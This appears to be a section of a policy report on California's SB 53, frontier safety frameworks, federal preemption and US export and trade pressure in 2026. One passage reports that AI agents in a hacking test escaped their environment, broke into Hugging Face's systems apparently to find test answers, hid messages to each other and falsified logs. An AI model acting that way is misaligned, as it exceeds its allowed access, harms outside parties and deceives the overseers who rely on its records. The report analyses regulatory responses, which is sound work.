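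Developers do not always write separate safety documents for each market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the company's safety framework under California's law and the public summary that the EU's code requires, presumably because one document is less work than two. The framework OpenAI uses for California therefore covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, a category that the EU's code requires but that is not part of California's definition of catastrophic risk.

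Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected companies to apply EU rules worldwide mainly where large American firms offered systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The EU has postponed its rules for those systems, so nobody can test that prediction yet. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, warns that the Act imposes significant compliance costs on American companies. High costs would not show that the Act changes how companies develop AI, because a company can spend a lot on documents without changing its model.

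### Products that came late or not at all

Companies have often delayed AI products in one market, though mostly over privacy or competition rules:

- **Italy, 2023.** The data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check for Italian users, and a form with which Europeans could object to the use of their data in training.
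- **The European Union, 2023.** Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries in May but left out the EU until July, after talks with the Irish data regulator.
- **The European Union, 2024.** Meta withheld from Europeans the licence for its Llama models that could process images, though it let them use products that others had built on those models.
- **Switzerland and Norway, 2025.** OpenAI left both countries out, along with the EU, when it extended its web-browsing agent Operator to most other places in February.

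In Europe the companies nearly always changed the timing or the product, not the underlying model. Italy got its changes within a month, which suggests that a country of 59 million people can obtain modest concessions on its own. Switzerland's experience is less encouraging for small states. It is outside the EU, but OpenAI treated it as part of the EU market, so Swiss customers had to wait even though their government hadn't asked for anything.

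Companies have also withheld products from some American states. Illinois has had a strict law on face scans and other biometric data since 2008. Sony does not sell its Aibo robot dog there, because the dog recognises faces. In 2018 Google offered a feature that matched users' selfies with paintings, but not in Illinois or in Texas, which has a similar law. Both companies kept using the technology elsewhere.

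xAI combined both responses when it restricted its chatbot, Grok. In January 2026, users were generating sexualised images of real people with Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service, and other governments opened investigations. xAI then stopped Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing anywhere in the world, and blocked a broader set of such images only where they were illegal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent the company a cease-and-desist letter that month, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but xAI had already announced its changes. The worldwide change probably owed more to public disgust and the combined pressure than to any one government.

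### What developers published under SB 53

When SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026, OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, both companies have kept those voluntary policies and now publish a separate document for regulators. Anthropic released its document in December 2025.

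OpenAI's regulatory document defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. It gives no tiers for manipulation, which OpenAI calls an exploratory area. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the law mostly led OpenAI to rename its existing thresholds. The upper two tiers repeat the "high" and "critical" thresholds of its 2025 Preparedness Framework almost word for word. For example, a model that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help is tier 3 in the regulatory document and "critical" in the framework.

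The tiers for loss of control are newer. A model reaches the second tier if it can do an expert's complex work and reliably avoid detection across several kinds of test. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory too. The EU's code also requires developers to assess loss of control, so the tiers cannot be attributed to California alone.

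A developer that keeps two documents can put its firmest promises in the voluntary one and more cautious promises in the one it labels its legal framework. OpenAI writes that its regulatory document meets the "baseline legal requirements", while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. In the regulatory document, OpenAI commits to using risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". Legal liability may have made the public promises vaguer, although OpenAI's lawyers could have wanted the same wording for the EU.

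### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made its first complaint within six weeks of the law taking effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

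OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

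The dispute shows a weakness in holding companies to promises they write themselves. The company can say what an unclear promise meant after releasing the model, and the state then has to prove that explanation wrong. A longer framework would not help unless its conditions were specific enough for an outsider to check.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI had not published risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" in its compliance and called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. OpenAI had used that older framework to assess all these models, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity.

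The missing cybersecurity tier is probably a paperwork failure, because the "critical" rating conveys nearly the same information as tier 3. The complaint about loss of control is more serious. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk, so the older ratings could not replace the missing tier. If a court found three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, about 0.015% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025.

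### An incident below the reporting threshold

In June and July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were apparently looking for answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

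Most of SB 53's reporting duties apply only after a death, an injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in caused none of these. However, the clause on models that deceive their developer does not require an injury.

That clause arguably did apply. METR, an outside research group that tests AI models, found that agents had left one another hidden messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so the law's exception for tests meant to provoke deception may not have excused the company from reporting. The state would still have had to conclude that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. New York and Illinois have copied the clause, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped unless officials there had interpreted it more broadly.

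Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. In April, Gomez and colleagues had already identified related gaps when they compared SB 53 with the EU's rules. The law does not require developers to report near misses, and it has no way to combine related incidents that each fall below the threshold. It also has no rule for harm that is small so far but irreversible.

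Senator Scott Wiener believes that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. That seems plausible. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways its user had not requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it did not require an injury. (Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, partly on his record on AI.)

Other states responded without a frontier AI law. On 3 August, a 15-state coalition led by Iowa demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta also opened an investigation. He could draw on an agreement from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, in which the company promised an internal committee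 to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. General powers and an older agreement were thus more useful to the states than the law written for frontier models.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it was the first large developer to request changes to the law. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.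 The new duty apparently would not cover a model that deceived only its own developer.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 a year before it asked California for more regulation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suggests that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that cannot afford the same staff and monitoring. He adds that the protections in those rules may still be necessary. SB 53's $500 million revenue test weakens the concern about rivals, as long as legislators also apply it to the new duties.

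OpenAI had already begun to change its practices. It paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, and said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that adopts such safeguards alone has good reason to want its competitors to adopt them too. This is the clearest case in which a state law could preserve safer practices that developers might otherwise abandon under competitive pressure.

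The legislature had little time to respond, because its session ended on 31 August. The two AI laws Governor Newsom signed in September do not cover incident reports. His administration's November recommendations go beyond OpenAI's request but need new legislation, so OpenAI's position in 2027 will show whether it supports strict rules as well as the narrow one it proposed.

### What California can verify

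California can check whether a large developer has published a framework and a report on each new model, because both are public. It can also check whether the two documents contradict each other, as the Midas Project did without any official powers. The California Legislature gave members of the public, as well as companies, a way to report incidents. Officials may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

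It is much harder for the state to find out whether a company tested a model properly or failed to report an incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and no outside auditor has to check the explanation. Employees could reveal what the documents leave out, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of workers the law protects. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

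The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what the state is missing. OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access to 18 days of records, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They produced the most detailed public account of the incident, but OpenAI decided which questions they could ask.

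Ziosi and colleagues treat these weaknesses as matters California can still settle as it carries out the law. Officials have to decide how much detail to expect in a framework, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research, because models could then change too quickly for yearly updates to the rules. Guidance can make frameworks clearer, but officials would need another law to get access to a model or make a developer hire an auditor.

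### Which duties changed conduct

The requirement in California's SB 53 to publish a framework has mostly formalized what developers already did. Wiener's own press release said the law "codifies these voluntary commitments" so that all companies face the same expectations. The law probably led developers to write separate regulatory documents and set up procedures for deciding whether an incident is reportable. The state now also receives quarterly summaries of internal risks. These are small changes in conduct (the fourth level of influence). There is no public evidence that any developer ran a test, delayed a model or strengthened its security because of SB 53.

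The largest known change, OpenAI's pause in its work on Astra, followed an accident that the law did not cover. OpenAI may have paused partly because it feared investigations and new legislation, but embarrassment and the danger itself could be enough to explain the decision.

California's first summary of incidents, due in January 2027, will provide only a little evidence of whether its law changes how developers behave. If the summary contains no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing qualified or companies failed to report. New York's law will allow a better comparison. If the office that runs it interprets the clause on deception more broadly than California does, and developers then report incidents there that they did not report to California, those additional reports will show the rule's effect.

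To measure the effect on testing, researchers need to know how long each developer tested its models before and after January 2026, what it found and whether it delayed a release. They could then compare developers above and below the $500 million revenue line, since only those above it must follow a framework. Both groups are small, so one unusual developer could distort the result. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will see some of this information and could publish it in a common format.

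A testing institute in Singapore or Zurich could test divisibility now, without anyone's permission. It could send the same few hundred requests to a model from accounts in several countries, then compare the refusals and the release dates. If one jurisdiction tightened its rules and the model then began refusing the same requests everywhere, that would support Iradukunda. If the answers changed only in that jurisdiction, the developer would be splitting its product, and customers elsewhere would not benefit from the rule.

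## Whether national governments can override, retaliate or cut off access

A US state law that changes how a developer behaves lasts only as long as Congress and the courts leave it in place. No higher legislature can override Singapore's laws, but the United States can respond to them with tariffs or stop Singaporeans from using American models.

### Legal routes against a state law

The US Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find a state law preempted where it conflicts with a federal one, as the Supreme Court did with Massachusetts's Burma sanctions, or where federal rules leave no room for state ones. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI statute, so state laws on frontier AI have little federal law to conflict with.

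An executive order cannot void a state law by itself, because it only tells federal officials how to use the powers they already have. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts by memorandum to give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not bind the state. Federal agencies can displace state law, but only with authority from Congress. After the Federal Communications Commission repealed most of its rules on how internet providers treat traffic, it tried to stop states from writing their own. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency lacked the power to impose a blanket ban on state rules.

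The US federal government can also pressure states by attaching conditions to their funding. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In 2012 it ruled that threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding was coercion. Congress generally has to set these conditions, so a president who adds new ones to existing grants risks a lawsuit.

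The Justice Department or a company can also ask a court to strike down a state law as unconstitutional. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue for one such challenge in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that this power limits state laws even when Congress has not acted. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders or place burdens on interstate trade that are "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.

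The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Farmers could follow the rule everywhere, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there, which are the same choices a frontier developer has.

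But the doctrine survived the pork case. Six justices wanted to keep weighing burdens against benefits, and four of them thought the farmers' challenge should have gone ahead. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales entirely outside the state.

Perault and Ramaswamy think state AI laws are vulnerable on similar grounds. When New York's RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's signature, they objected that it could bind a developer outside New York merely because another company used its model in the state. They were most concerned about start-ups without lawyers or compliance staff. That concern has little bearing on the final frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It is hard to argue that a safety framework costing such a company a few million dollars is an excessive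 burden.

The challenge would be somewhat stronger against Illinois, because its audit rule mainly affects how companies in other states work. A free-speech challenge may be a greater threat to all three laws. Perault and Ramaswamy point to rulings in which the federal appeals court covering California found that comparable disclosure rules for social media companies burdened free speech. A company could argue that a description of its approach to catastrophic risk is also an opinion that the state may not force it to publish.

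### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the White House then tried and failed to put the ban into a defence bill.

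President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to CSIS, it created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. The funding included money left over from a $42 billion broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national framework that would displace existing and future state AI laws.

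The best-known case to follow the order concerned a Colorado law on discrimination rather than frontier safety. The 2024 law required companies to take care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case that month, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before the court ruled on whether the original was constitutional.

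The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but the state was already backing away from its law. The legislature had delayed it in 2025, and Governor Jared Polis had supported a federal moratorium. The case also produced no ruling that the federal government could use against California.

In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, published a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", because similar duties would apply nationally and state attorneys general could still enforce them. The draft would also have overridden two other Californian requirements, on summaries of training data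 and on watermarks.

Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

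The two sponsors responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

In September, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. It would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases. It would also override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

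The elections of 3 November changed who will write the next version. Democrats won both chambers (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), but Trump can still veto a bill (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto if every member voted.

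Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and has narrower preemption, and thinks Trump might sign it. The forecast is reasonable about Congress but much less certain about Trump. Unless the FRONTIER Act becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Trahan is already preparing an update that would place independent evaluators inside the largest developers, require reports of near misses and let the government pause a model.

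### Defeat or success for the states?

The ten-year moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them, a clear defeat for the states. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is different because it takes much of its content from the state laws it would displace. It uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same clause on models that deceive their developers. It also adopts the yearly compliance audit that only Illinois requires.

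| | Three state laws | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with full framework duties | More than $500 million in revenue a year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Content of the framework | Set subjects, but the company chooses its own standards | Federal minimum requirements |
| Yearly audit of compliance | Illinois only, from 2028 | Yes |
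| Outside assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | No | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Theft of model weights that injures no one | No report required | Report required |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million a day |
| Power to suspend a dangerous model | No | Yes, for the Secretary of Commerce |

Several of these changes would correct weaknesses in the state laws. The spending test would cover a laboratory that has spent billions on research but sold very little. A federal official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer comply just by keeping weak promises. The bill also counts any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if it harms no one, so it would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

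Under the FRONTIER Act, states would in return give up the power to place new substantive duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three state frontier laws as targets. The June draft's ban would have ended after three years, but this narrower one has no end date.

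The clause on incident reports is particularly broad. It covers safety incidents involving any AI model, so a state could not easily require reports from developers of smaller models that the federal law leaves out. The preemption clause does not mention state powers to shut down a model or ban its release, even though these would burden a developer far more than a reporting requirement. A state that adopted such a power could argue that Congress had not preempted it. The developer would reply that the power conflicted with the federal system for suspending models, and a court might well agree.

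States would keep some other channels of influence. They could still set terms for the AI they buy, protect children and enforce general consumer law. Their attorneys general could ask for the federal reports and could sue developers under the federal act, but they could not start a case against a company that the US Attorney General was already suing over the same violation.

Enforcement would then depend much more on one administration. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who writes the minimum requirements and licenses the evaluators. That official could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If the next administration wrote weak requirements, California could sue over violations of them but not write stronger ones.

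The states would deserve part of the credit for such a law. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill creates a uniform standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". The state laws therefore gave Congress a reason to act as well as a text to copy, much as the prospect of differing state car standards led to federal preemption in 1967. Anthropic's Mythos and the summer's security incidents also increased the pressure on Congress to act, and it is unclear whether it would have written a similar bill without California and Illinois.

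If Congress preempted state rules through a law like the FRONTIER Act, the states would have succeeded at the third level of influence, changing a larger jurisdiction's law. They would lose if Congress dropped the new federal duties during negotiations but kept the ban on state rules. To protect themselves, states could ask for an end date on the ban, as in the June draft, or for the right to keep stricter rules.

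### The argument for one national rule

In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), Thierer, of the R Street Institute, asked Congress to override state rules for frontier models. He told a House subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country. He said companies would have to follow conflicting definitions and duties, and that this would be hardest for small ones.

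The number of bills is a poor guide to the burden on frontier developers, because most of them concerned other subjects. The three frontier laws that passed are similar enough that one incident report, filed promptly, can satisfy all three. That similarity may not last, because the 2026 proposals in California and Michigan would create larger differences.

Thierer also objects that voters in Texas or Ohio may have to live with decisions made in Sacramento, because developers usually have to follow the rules of the largest states. A state that wants to try lighter regulation then cannot, because companies are already following California's rule. This is a serious argument, particularly against rules that change the model itself. It is weaker against existing laws, which mostly require documents and reports, such as published safety frameworks, that take nothing away from customers in other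 states.

Thierer also argues that state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. California's handling of the Hugging Face incident supports the point about expertise. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from five leading companies before release, and no state has anything similar. But these agreements are voluntary, so developers have no general duty to accept the tests. Congress could give states access to federal findings without taking away their power to make rules.

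Perault and Ramaswamy propose that Congress govern how companies develop models and that states police harmful uses, such as fraud. They say that federal inaction does not give states the right to regulate development themselves. The Constitution's limits on states do apply even when Congress has not acted, but the pork case shows that those limits leave states considerable room.

### The argument for state experiments

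CSIS sees the states as laboratories for trying different rules before Congress chooses one. On this view, letting state laws develop could bring a national law sooner and reduce the fragmentation that companies complain about. Trahan likewise calls the state laws a "blueprint", though her bill would displace them.

No state has yet published results from its frontier AI law, so a federal law passed early in 2027 could end these state experiments before they produce much evidence about safety. Congress could avoid this by letting Illinois run its first audits under state law and comparing them with federal audits.

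The laboratory argument also does not justify permanent differences between states. If one auditing method proved clearly better, a single national rule based on it would make sense. A federal minimum that states could exceed would let them keep experimenting, but companies would lose the uniformity that makes them willing to accept federal regulation. The dispute in 2027 will probably be over this tradeoff between state experiments and uniformity.

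### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

People outside the United States can lose access to an American model for reasons unrelated to their own government's rules. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that it applied to people "whether inside or outside the United States".

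The government used export controls, which limit the goods and technologies foreigners may receive. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California can count as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

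The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns with Anthropic, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Customers had been without the models for about 18 days.

The stated reason was national security, and there is no evidence that the US government was punishing a foreign AI law. Switzerland and Singapore lost access along with everyone else. A small state therefore cannot guarantee access by declining to regulate developers, which weakens one reason for giving up on safety rules. But the episode showed that the US government can cut off access to a model within a day, without a vote in Congress.

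A cut-off aimed at one small country would probably be easier to carry out than the June order. Developers already block products by country, whereas Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality. The company would also have less reason to resist. The June order cost Anthropic all sales of its two best models, which gave it a strong interest in settling quickly. An order covering only Iceland would have cost it very little.

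The FRONTIER Act would limit this power by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the secretary renewed it. But an order could apply to particular categories of people, which might include foreigners. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the bill gives no such right to a foreign government whose hospitals had lost access to the model. The president could also try to use export controls again by giving a different reason.

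### Tariffs and foreign technology rules

The United States has threatened trade retaliation over technology rules more often than it has restricted access to models. The clearest example is Canada, which planned to collect a 3% tax on the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and Canada dropped it two days later. The talks resumed, but the United States still raised its tariff on many Canadian goods to 35% on 1 August.

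That August, Trump said that any country with digital taxes or rules for online platforms and markets would face extra tariffs and limits on exports of American technology and chips unless it removed those measures. The EU still fined Google €2.95 billion in September and X €120 million in December. The US trade office then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named the AI developer Mistral among the possible targets. A week later the State Department denied visas to five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the EU's rules for platforms.

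Canada and the EU behaved differently partly because of what each could lose. Canada sends roughly three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while the EU has a much larger market and can impose serious tariffs of its own. A small state is exposed like Canada but has even less to threaten in return.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The president can still impose tariffs under other laws. Some of these require an investigation first, which gives a threatened country more time to negotiate or find allies. The extra time does little to help a country that also fears losing military protection.

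Trade agreements can also limit safety rules in advance. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally stops Canada from demanding a company's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling software, except in specific investigations by a regulator. Canada could therefore probably examine a model after an incident, but requiring every developer to open its models to government testers before selling them might lead to a dispute. It is uncertain whether the clause covers model weights. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a deal in which it similarly promised not to demand source code or proprietary technology from American companies as a condition of doing business.

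None of these disputes was about tests for catastrophic risk. The US government would probably tolerate a requirement to send a foreign government a copy of an incident report more easily than taxes or large fines, because the requirement doesn't take money from American companies. This is particularly true if New York required the same report. The US reaction to a costly safety rule is harder to predict, since even the EU has not yet ordered an American developer to withdraw a model.

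### How dependence weakens a small state

In the previous section's invented example, a developer earned $20 million a year in profit from a small country. Suppose the country's businesses and public services gained $500 million a year from using the developer's models. An 18-day interruption would cost the country about $25 million, more than the developer would lose by staying out of the country for a year. The government might still threaten to ban the models, but the developer would have good reason to doubt that it would do so.

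This imbalance grows as a country relies more on AI. A ministry that uses a model to draft letters can go back to writing them itself, but a hospital that has rebuilt its appointments and records around one model cannot change suppliers quickly. A safety rule is therefore easier to defend before many services depend on the product, although at that stage the country is also worth less to the developer as a customer.

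A government can reduce its exposure by requiring public services to work with at least two suppliers. Two American suppliers would help in a dispute with one company, but not if the US government cut off both. An open-weight model on local computers offers better protection, though it would be less capable than the best closed models. In the example, if a backup preserved 80% of the benefit, the same interruption would cost about $5 million instead of $25 million.

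A backup costs money, and a small state needs enough chips and skilled staff to run it. The state also has to accept that an open-weight model may have weaker safeguards than the closed one it replaces. But the backup would be useful in a technical failure or a repeat of the June order, even if the country never made any demands of a developer.

Franzen expects the new Congress to be a stronger counterweight to the president, whose decisions affect foreign access to American technology. Congress could require notice before a cut-off, or exempt hospitals and other essential services in allied countries. Small states have no votes in Congress, but their American suppliers have lobbyists there and want foreign customers to trust that the models will remain available.
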